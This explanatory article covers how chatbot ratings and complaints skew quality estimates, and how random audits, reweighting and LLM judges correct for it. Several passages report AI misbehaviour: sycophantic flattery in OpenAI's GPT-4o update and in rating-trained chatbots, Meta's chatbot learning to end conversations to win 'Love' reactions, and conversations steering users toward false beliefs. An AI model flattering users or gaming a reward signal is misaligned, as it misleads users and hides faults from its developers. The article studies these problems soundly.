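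These people discussed questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, so they were not choosing wrong answers over right ones. The researchers measured accuracy on different questions. The instructions also affected the chatbot's tone, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed with them. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

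Other experiments found a modest preference for sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who sought advice about conflicts with others rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. At least some users can therefore distinguish feeling understood from getting useful advice, but a single thumbs-up button doesn't let them indicate which they mean.

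Agreement is also sometimes the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. On average, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. A developer who discounted every thumbs-up for an agreeable answer would discard many valid ratings.

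### Justified refusals

A refusal disappoints the user even when the chatbot has good reason to refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to answers that gave partial help. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in whether people considered the response ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. This suggests that people were mostly reacting to how the chatbot responded. The figure for intent averages over all types of response, so it doesn't show whether people minded a refusal less when the request was harmful.

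A thumbs-down on a refusal can be fair criticism even when the decision to refuse was correct. A pharmacy's chatbot may be right to withhold prescription tablets but wrong to say only "I can't help with that" when it could have explained how to get a prescription. Separate labels for the decision to refuse and for how the chatbot explained it would record both judgments.

Refusals probably don't account for many complaints in ordinary chat. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in the LMSYS and WildChat samples, and were about as common among responses that drew complaints as among the rest. Those conversations involved older models, and a medical or legal chatbot may have to refuse more often.

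### Unstated wishes

Someone asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should be vegan. The complaint is sincere, but it is weak evidence of how good the recipe was for anyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give this example to explain why they filtered users' complaints. The language model they used for this judged that 47.9% of the complaints contained something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

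A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions, agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7%, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest. The filter was therefore fairly reliable, although others might dispute one person's view of what everyone would want. The other 52.1% of complaints may not all be personal wishes, because a message such as "that's wrong" could point to a real error yet give a developer little to apply to anyone.

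Some complaints about wishes the customer never stated do reveal a fault. If customers often object to gelatine, the pharmacy's chatbot could ask about dietary needs before it recommends a capsule. Whether it should have asked depends on the chain's policy, and one customer's thumbs-down isn't enough to decide that.

### The dispute over corrections in chat

Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that users' corrections are a noisy signal, even though a correction explains more than a rating button does and so should be easier to learn from. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each, one using the complaint and one using only the user's original message. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, then compared the two. The replacement that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward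 model was given the complaint, and only 19% when it wasn't.

The difference between 19% and 48% makes sense if complaints add information missing from the original question. A grader who doesn't know the user is vegan has no reason to prefer a vegan recipe. But even when the reward model had this information, the complaints gave no overall advantage.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on the replacement answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, models trained on the complaint-based answers did better than models trained on the fresh answers in three of four comparisons and about the same in the fourth. On WildBench, whose tasks are longer and more detailed, they did worse in all four. The researchers suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model less likely to follow detailed instructions closely.

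Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that corrections are of little use. They asked models to improve answers that users had complained about, with and without showing them the complaint. Another language model judged whether each new answer resolved the user's complaint.

| Model that improved the answer | Issues resolved without the complaint | Issues resolved with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
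| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared pairs in which only the answer based on the complaint resolved the issue. It chose that answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier research underrated feedback because automatic graders missed the improvements and often preferred changes in style to changes in substance.

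Their strongest evidence comes from errors they planted themselves. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model introduce four kinds of error. For example, it changed a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then tested how much the models benefited from more or less detailed feedback.

| What the feedback told the model | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
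|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| The answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem was | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The feedback in the second row is the closest to a thumbs-down. It helped both models, but much less than an explanation did. In the main experiment with planted errors, the LLM judge chose the only corrected answer just 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. Because the researchers knew what the errors were, these results are good evidence that the judge overlooked real corrections.

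But the simulated feedback was always meant to be accurate, unlike real users' complaints, and the evidence from real conversations is weaker. A human check of whether answers had resolved the issue gave a kappa of 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real examples. The low kappa makes the 70% and 89% uncertain, though it doesn't show how often the automatic grader was wrong. The benefit of feedback would look too small if the grader made random mistakes, and too large if it approved any answer that echoed the complaint.

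Resolving a complaint is also a narrower goal than improving an answer. A model given the complaint "make it shorter" will usually shorten the answer, but it may cut something important. The human annotators could not rule out new errors. The researchers did not check the judge's comparisons by hand because the answers were too long and specialised, so nobody knows how often, in real conversations, the judge was wrong to prefer the answer that left the complaint unresolved.

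The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues used complaints of all kinds, including those about personal wishes, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the complaints that seemed relevant to everyone, about half of them. One study also measured overall preference, while the other measured whether a particular fault was repaired. Together, they suggest that a specific correction is good evidence of what one user wanted, but that a developer needs further evidence before treating it as a fault in the answer. An LLM judge's preference is not enough to decide this, especially when the judge may miss the same problems as the chatbot.

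### What "Love" reactions reward

Positive ratings need the same scrutiny. Liu and colleagues found that in WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average, which suggests that users were praising good answers to clear, demanding questions. In LMSYS, such requests were of lower quality than average, partly because of the attempts, described earlier, to get round safety rules. Praise in WildChat was therefore better evidence of a good answer than praise in LMSYS.

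*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of training a chatbot to earn approval, using the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can give to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. These reactions were some sign of satisfaction, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. But only about 0.1% of messages received one, often at the end of a friendly conversation.

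The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a Love reaction. They treated every message without one as a negative example, although most users never react to anything. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, and it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

They then trained versions of the chatbot to score well on this reward model and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety, and tested those versions with real users.

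| Weight given to Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took Love reactions from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Both versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The high-weight version also started ending conversations for no reason with phrases like "bye, sending love!" In the original data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction. Training therefore taught the chatbot to say goodbye, although users had probably reacted because they enjoyed the conversation before it.

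The reward model had predicted Love reactions very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its predictions and the actual rate across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. That figure shows only that the model could predict how often people would press a heart, though a developer could easily take it as proof that the model was a good measure of quality.

### GPT-4o and sycophancy

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

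According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. The company still considered the ratings useful, writing that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

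The episode can't show how much harm the ratings alone did, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update is evidence of the danger of using ratings both to train a model and to approve it. Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, judging it partly by their thumbs ratings, and the results were good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will tend to pass a test based on them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term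 satisfaction.

### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

In their study of Claude's thumbs ratings, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might lead users to false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. In ordinary use, even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

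Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This was true of all three kinds of harm and consistent across subjects. In a small number of cases, the harm seemed to have happened. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still had an above-average share of thumbs-ups. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values, or accepted judgements that didn't reflect them, had a much lower share. Users in this second group often expressed regret, for example about having sent a message that Claude wrote. People who believed something false usually had no reason to regret it, so their ratings didn't reveal the harm.

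These users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. A user might have given a thumbs-up for sympathy or clear writing and paid little attention to the part that worried the researchers. The findings show that approval is poor evidence that a conversation was harmless, but they don't prove that users prefer to give up their judgement.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did little to change how common such replies were. The model didn't show the strong preference for disempowering replies that the thumbs ratings might have suggested, but it didn't reliably steer Claude towards safer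 answers either.

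## Can overall quality be estimated from skewed ratings?

The average rating measures quality among the conversations that users chose to rate. It matches the quality of all conversations only if satisfaction does not affect who leaves a rating. In the earlier example, 80% of 10,000 customers were satisfied, but only half of the 160 ratings were positive, so the ratings underestimated satisfaction by 30 percentage points.

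Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use an exact formula for this kind of error:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the number of conversations, *n* is the number with a rating, *σ* is the standard deviation of satisfaction across all conversations, and *ρ* is the correlation between being satisfied and leaving a rating. For the pharmacy chain, *ρ* is only −0.096, but so few customers leave ratings that the middle term is 7.8. With a *σ* of 0.4, the error is −0.30.

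Bradley and colleagues applied the formula to surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, where official records gave the true figure. A survey of Facebook users received about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. It was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. A panel of about 1,000, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by about 4 points. By the same measure, the pharmacy chain's 160 ratings are about as informative as ratings from two customers chosen at random.

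*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of the Facebook survey, argues that no single number captures a survey's usefulness, and that this one doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. Ratings can track trends if the bias stays the same. If dissatisfied customers remain four times as likely to respond, a rise in positive ratings from 50% to 60% means that true satisfaction rose from 80% to about 86%. But the bias may change, as it did in the vaccination surveys, where the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May.

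### Reweighting by topic

If some topics attract more ratings than others, a developer can correct for this with post-stratification. This means calculating the share of positive ratings within each topic, then averaging those shares, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. The table applies this method to the earlier example, in which half the questions are about medicines and half about opening hours. It shows one case where satisfied and dissatisfied customers within each topic are equally likely to leave a rating, and another where dissatisfied customers are four times as likely to leave one.

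| | True satisfaction | Positive ratings, equal response | Positive ratings, unequal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Opening hours | 96% | 96% | 86% |
| All ratings together | 78% | 63% | 30% |
| Reweighted by topic | 78% | 78% | 56% |

Reweighting gives the right answer in the first case. In the second, it removes the distortion between topics but not within them, so the estimate is still more than 20 points too low.

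Inverse-probability weighting gives each rating a weight of one divided by the probability that it would be given. If customers rate one in 50 medicine answers, each of those ratings stands for 50 conversations. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied it to recommender systems, where people also choose what to rate. When the developer estimates a single response rate for each topic, the method gives the same result as post-stratification. To get a correct result, the developer would need separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied customers, which it doesn't know.

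Reweighting by type of user has the same weakness. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) uses a version called raking, which adjusts the weights until the respondents resemble the user population on several characteristics. The US Census Bureau weighted its vaccination survey by age, sex, education and race, among other things, and still overestimated uptake by 14 points. Vaccinated people were probably more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age and education.

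### Two counts and three unknowns

Within a topic, a developer can observe the number of good ratings and the number of bad ones. These two counts depend on three unknowns: the share of customers who are satisfied, the response rate of satisfied customers, and the response rate of dissatisfied customers. Different levels of satisfaction can therefore produce the same counts, and not only the same positive share, as shown earlier. The table shows three versions of the pharmacy chain's 10,000 conversations.

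| Satisfied customers | Satisfied who respond | Dissatisfied who respond | Good ratings | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 80 | 80 |
| 20% | 4% | 1% | 80 | 80 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind can't solve it, because the three versions would still match even with a million conversations.

Without any assumption about the customers who didn't respond, the chain can conclude only that between 0.8% and 99.2% were satisfied. The gap between these limits equals the share of customers who didn't respond, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out the general form of this result. The limits are closer together when more people respond. For example, the Alexa chatbot Sounding Board had an average rating of 3.65 from 43% of conversations, so the average for all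 conversations must lie between 2.1 and 4.4.

To narrow the range further, the developer needs either an assumption or new information. For example, if the developer assumes that dissatisfied customers are between one and five times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the pharmacy chain's true satisfaction rate is between 50% and 83%.

### The Cisco simulation

Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco tested how well such assumptions work in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (May 2026). They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as good, which made the true quality 62.5%. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics, and the researchers dropped the 49% of answers whose prompts fitted none. A developer who copied the method would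 therefore learn little about unusual questions.

They then hid the scores and simulated users rating the answers. In each topic, users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers and were between 1 and 10 times as likely to rate a bad one. This produced about 1,700 ratings, covering 16.7% of the remaining answers.

The researchers compared the raw average and inverse-probability weighting with five Bayesian models, which start with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrow it using the data.

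| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 26.2% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | – |
| Bayesian, satisfaction doesn't affect response within a topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Bayesian, same two response rates in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Bayesian, no topics | 37.1% | 18.7% to 58.6% |
| Bayesian, two response rates per topic, weak assumptions | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
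| Bayesian, two response rates per topic, informed assumptions | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Only the informed model's interval contained the true value. That model assumed that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, and it allowed both figures to vary somewhat. Two of the other models gave narrow intervals far from the true value, which could mislead a developer more than wide intervals would.

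The informed model did better because its assumptions were close to the simulated response rates. It assumed that users rate 7% of good answers, exactly the middle of the simulated range of 2% to 12%, and its ratio of 2.5 was close to the simulation's median of about 3.2. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate. Users gave good ratings to 4.4% of answers, so by a rough calculation, a rate of 7% implies that about 62% of answers are good, while 10% would imply 44% and 5% would imply 87%.

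Morandi and Viswanathan also varied the strength of the bias while keeping the model's assumptions fixed. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth, in percentage points.

| Highest possible ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response | Raw average | Inverse-probability weighting | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect of dissatisfaction) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
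| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The informed model did much better than the others when dissatisfied users responded more. When dissatisfaction had no effect on response rates, it did worse than the raw average because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist. The simulation didn't test cases where satisfied users responded more, which would presumably have made the error larger.

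In 50 further simulations, the informed model's interval always contained the true value, but the intervals were typically 40 points wide. The response rates always came from the same ranges, so these simulations didn't test what happens when the assumptions are badly wrong.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers estimate the assumptions from their own chatbot's feedback, using a shortcut that supposes about half of all answers are good. In their example, 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, which the shortcut converts into a 10% response rate for satisfied users and a ratio of 2. But putting values obtained this way back into the equations gives a quality of 50%, whatever the ratings were.

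The researchers reply that their ranges are wide enough to allow for other levels of quality. The interval then reflects the uncertainty better, but its centre still comes from the guess. The researchers recommend setting the assumptions once and keeping them fixed. A developer who does this could still use the model to detect later changes in quality, provided that users' habits don't change. The researchers also advise checking the assumptions against a small set of labelled answers.

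The paper's introduction gives a more dramatic example, a working chatbot whose ratings suggested 34% quality when the true figure was 83%. If both numbers are right, dissatisfied users were more than nine times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. Morandi and Viswanathan attribute the figures to an earlier disclosure by Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. Its public abstract doesn't name the product, give any data or explain how the true quality was measured. The later paper calls the 83% "recovered", which suggests it came from a correction method and not from people checking the answers. Until the details are public, the figures are poor evidence of how large the bias usually is.

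### Using the transcripts of unrated conversations

A language model can assess every customer's transcript, including those from customers who left no rating. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) shows how these assessments can supply the missing equation for estimating overall quality, even if they are often wrong.

In the simplest version, an LLM judge decides whether each conversation resolved the customer's problem. Say it answers yes for 90% of the conversations with good ratings, 30% of those with bad ratings, and 78% of all conversations. If the first two percentages also hold for silent customers, and *q* is the share of customers who are satisfied, then

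0.78 = 0.90*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*)

which gives a *q* of 80%. The judge's mistakes do no harm here, because the equation already accounts for them.

The method assumes that, among equally satisfied customers, the judge's verdict is unrelated to whether they leave a rating. This could easily be false, because the judge may be more likely to detect an obvious failure than a subtle one, and customers may be more likely to give it a thumbs-down. If the judge answers yes for 50% of all dissatisfied customers, but for only 30% of those who leave a rating, the method will estimate satisfaction at 87% when it is 80%. This error can't be detected from the ratings and transcripts, so Chen and colleagues show how to widen the estimate to allow for limited violations of the assumption.

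The test of the method used 3,300 Chinese customer-service conversations that annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing invented customers determined which ratings were hidden. Using the transcripts narrowed the possible range for the average rating from 2.05 points to 0.23, and the midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average. Asking the model factual questions about whether the problem was solved worked better than asking it to imitate the customer, because imitation also picked up personality traits that affect who responds.

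These results are encouraging, but the customers' decisions not to rate were simulated. The 2.05 also implies that only about half the ratings were missing, whereas chatbot users often rate fewer than one answer in 20. With so few ratings, the developer would have a less precise estimate of how the judge's verdicts relate to satisfaction.

### Auditing a random sample

A developer can avoid guessing about response rates by choosing conversations at random and having annotators label the answers, whether or not the user left a rating. The accuracy of the resulting quality estimate depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the amount of traffic.

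In the Cisco simulation, the informed model's interval was about 34 points wide. If the labels are free of errors, about 30 randomly chosen answers give an interval of the same width, and 400 answers narrow it to about 5 points on either side of the estimate. At five minutes per answer and Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour, 400 expert labels would cost about $2,900. By Bradley and colleagues' measure, the 1,700 simulated ratings were equivalent to about two randomly chosen answers.

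The sample can include extra cases from a rare but important topic. If drug interactions make up 2% of questions, a random sample of 400 would contain about eight questions on them. The pharmacy chain could instead audit 100 answers about interactions and 300 about everything else. If 60% of the first group and 85% of the second pass, the estimated overall pass rate is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 85%, or 84.5%. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but it works here because the developer chose the sampling probabilities.

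An LLM judge can make the audit more precise. The judge grades all the traffic, and the developer uses the audited answers to measure and subtract its average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected quality = judge's pass rate on all traffic − (judge's pass rate − annotators' pass rate on the audited answers)

If the judge passes 85% of all answers, and passes 86% of the audited answers when pharmacists pass 80%, the corrected figure is 79%.

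How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the pharmacists disagree. With 10,000 answers graded by the judge and 400 audited, the margin of error would fall from 4.0 points for the audit alone to 3.1 if they disagreed on 10% of answers. If they disagreed on 25%, it would rise to 4.9, and the developer would do better to use the audit alone.

The correction also requires a random audit. Checking the judge only on answers that users complained about would measure its errors on an unrepresentative sample. Even with a random audit, a single correction can be wrong for individual topics, since judges make more mistakes on harder questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between a corrected answer and one that still contained an error. It chose correctly 88% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without help, and 72% where it had needed feedback.

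Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if a developer checks them repeatedly and stops labelling as soon as they are narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method designed for this kind of stopping, which combines human and LLM labels. In the paper's experiments, the method needed fewer human labels than two similar methods to reach narrow intervals.

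### What an audit can miss

The estimate of 30 answers assumes perfect labels, which no group of annotators provides. Suppose pharmacists wrongly fail 10% of good answers and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones. A chatbot whose true quality is 80% will score 74%, and a larger audit will only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Research on audits often leaves this problem out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for example, studies partial human checks on multiple-choice tests with known answers and doesn't fully model errors in human labels.

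The chain should also divide the answers among several pharmacists so that one person's leniency doesn't decide the result. Where pharmacists disagree for good reasons, the audit estimates the share of answers that an average pharmacist would pass.

Annotators also have to guess what the customer wanted. An audit and a satisfaction survey therefore measure different things, and a gap between them doesn't prove that either is biased. The Cisco simulation couldn't show such a gap, because GPT-4's score determined both an answer's true quality and the rating a simulated user would give it.

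### Asking a random sample of users

To measure satisfaction, the developer has to ask users, and can choose them at random. Large companies have done this for years. Müller and Sedley describe Google's Happiness Tracking Surveys in *HaTS*. The surveys appear inside Google's products and track users' attitudes over time.

LinkedIn doesn't email members a survey if they have received one in the past 30 days. Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Scalable Online Survey Framework* that drawing names at random from the eligible members each day would gradually fill the sample with occasional users, because frequent users would be selected early and then excluded. LinkedIn instead divides all its members into random groups in advance and surveys the groups in turn.

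Surveys that follow a particular action have the opposite problem. If the pharmacy chain sends a survey after 1% of conversations, a customer who has ten conversations has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one. That is appropriate for measuring the average conversation, but it gives frequent users too much weight if the chain wants to know about the average customer.

Even when a survey goes to a random sample of users, they choose whether to answer it. Duan and colleagues cite an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys, which is no higher than the rate for many feedback buttons. They also warn that after a redesign, people who dislike the change are more likely to respond. A survey could then make the new version look worse even if most users prefer it.

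Even a good response rate leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the chain asks 400 random customers whether the answer helped. Of the 240 who reply, 204 (85%) say yes. The true figure for all 400 could be anywhere from 51%, if the answer helped none of the other 160, to 91%, if it helped all of them.

The chain can reduce this uncertainty by following up with a random sample of the customers who gave no rating, perhaps by phone or with a small payment. If it reaches 40 of them and 28 say they were satisfied, the estimate becomes 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70%, or 79%. This works only if nearly everyone in the follow-up sample responds, but persuading 40 people to respond is much easier than getting every customer to press a button. If pharmacists audit the same 400 conversations, the chain can also measure how often satisfied customers received answers that the pharmacists would fail.

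## How should complaints be used in a test set?

A random audit can show how often a chatbot gives good answers, but it will usually miss a rare fault, so many developers also turn complaints into test cases. Langfuse's *Turn user feedback on AI responses into evaluation datasets*, a guide from a maker of testing software, recommends treating every negative rating as a candidate. The developer finds the conversation behind each thumbs-down, has an expert write the answer the user should have received, and tests every later version of the chatbot on the same question.

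Other companies do much the same. Engineers at Zapier, which makes office automation software, turn failures found through user feedback into tests (AI Engineer, 2025). *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes tests at the video-editing company Descript that are built from real users' projects and give results within six hours of a change of model.

### What complaints add to a random sample

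Suppose the pharmacy chain has 100,000 conversations a month, and its chatbot confuses two similarly named tablets in one conversation in 1,000. A random audit of 400 conversations has a 33% chance of including one of these mistakes. The chain would have to audit about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. But 100 customers a month read about the wrong tablet, and if each of them has a 5% chance of complaining, the chain has a 99% chance of receiving at least one complaint that month.

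Even very large samples may be too small to measure rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI did not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Complaints can't replace the audit, because customers don't report errors they don't notice, such as the missing kidney warning.

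### Mixing complaints with other cases

Suppose customers flag 0.5% of the chain's conversations, and the current chatbot passes 60% of the flagged questions when the chain tries them again and 92% of the others. The chatbot would score 76% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives 0.005 × 60% + 0.995 × 92%, or 91.8%.

An equal mix can also favour the wrong version, as this comparison with an invented new version shows.

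| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged questions | 60% | 80% |
| All other questions | 92% | 90% |
| Equal mix | 76% | 85% |
| Weighted by traffic | 91.8% | 90.0% |

For every 100,000 conversations, the new version would fix 100 of the flagged kind and spoil 1,990 others. The chain might still prefer it if a flagged failure did at least 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one. But somebody should make that judgement openly, not leave it to the proportions of the test set.

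OpenAI's results contain a much larger gap. The company tests its models on "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that GPT-5.4 broke the company's harassment policy on 21% of these prompts. For ordinary conversations, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates a rate of about 0.05%, and Williams and colleagues later measured 0.06% in actual use. OpenAI warns that error rates on the challenging prompts don't represent average traffic. A test set of complaints would distort the rate in the same way, although OpenAI did not pick these prompts by thumbs-down.

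### Choosing questions that one version failed

Complaints also come from people who used one particular version of the chatbot. Suppose two versions each fail a random 10% of questions, and their failures are unrelated. The developer collects the questions that the current version got wrong and tries the new version on them. The current version's recorded score on these questions is 0%, while the new version scores about 90%, even though the two are equally good. Collecting the new version's failures instead would have reversed the scores.

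Running both versions again on the same questions can expose the mistake. A language model may answer a question differently each time, so some of the current version's failures were due to chance. The rerun corrects for chance but not for questions that the current version always gets wrong.

| How the developer compares the versions | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures against new answers | 0% | 90% |
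| Rerun of both, if every failure was bad luck | 90% | 90% |
| Rerun of both, if half the failures are permanent | 47% | 90% |
| Rerun of both, if every failure is permanent | 0% | 90% |
| Fresh random questions | 90% | 90% |

Only the fresh questions give the right result regardless of what caused the failures, because the developer chose them without looking at either version's answers.

The same effect appears in published comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that two older models scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on a test of attempts to get round a model's safety rules. OpenAI had expected this because the attacks were meant to defeat earlier models. For its GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI used questions on which users had flagged factual errors, and found that the new model's responses were 18% less likely than GPT-5.2's to contain an error. If many of those complaints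 were about GPT-5.2, the selection of questions would explain part of the difference, and the improvement on ordinary questions would be smaller.

### A design with separate parts

A developer can avoid both errors by keeping complaints separate from the cases used to measure overall quality. The table lists the steps in this design and the main support for each.

| Step | What it prevents | Main support |
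|---|---|---|
| Draw a random sample to estimate quality | Treating complaints as typical | Statistical argument, with some evidence from OpenAI |
| Keep a separate set of complaints | The return of a known fault | Statistical argument and developers' experience |
| Record how likely each case was to be chosen | Wrong weights | Statistical argument |
| Hide the user's rating from annotators | Labels that copy the user's opinion | Indirect experimental evidence |
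| Collect extra labels on disputed cases | One person's slip or opinion deciding the label | Evidence on how often experts disagree |
| Keep the original labels | Losing the reasons for a disagreement | Mostly argument |
| Include questions with known good answers | Over-correction | Developers' experience |

### The random sample

The random audit described earlier should use recent conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a similar approach at OpenAI. They took a random sample of conversations with one model, removed the model's last answer from each, and had the next model write a new one. Another model counted instances of several kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, and the researchers compared these rates with the rates after the next model's release.

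In 13 cases, the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The random sample showed the correct direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for instance, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts, while the rate in actual use fell by 44%.

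The random sample's advantage is smaller than 12 against 7 suggests. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0% on those prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction. Without those three, the random sample was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the random sample was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, assuming that no rate would change was about as accurate overall as using the random sample. The results favour random samples for detecting large changes, but they come from one company and depend on a model's labels.

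The developer should also note which conversations could not enter the sample. Williams and colleagues left out people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, as well as conversations with attached files. A pharmacy's customers may be especially likely to withhold permission, and the estimate would then describe only the customers who gave it.

### Sampling probabilities

If the chain records how it chose each case, it can also use some complaints in the quality estimate, weighting them as it would rare topics in an audit. Suppose it audits 100 of the 500 flagged conversations and 400 of the other 99,500, choosing at random within each group. If 60 of the flagged answers and 368 of the others pass, the weighted estimate is 91.8%. The unweighted pass rate would be 428 out of 500, or 85.6%.

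The margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from the 400 unflagged cases, so auditing every remaining complaint would barely reduce it. When an employee adds a complaint because it looks interesting, nobody knows how likely it was to be chosen, so the chain should leave it out of the estimate.

### The complaint set

Before a complaint becomes a test case, someone has to check that it is about a fault in the answer. Langfuse advises reading a sample of complaints, since some users object to the chatbot's speed or tone. Twenty minutes of reading usually reveals two or three groups of similar failures.

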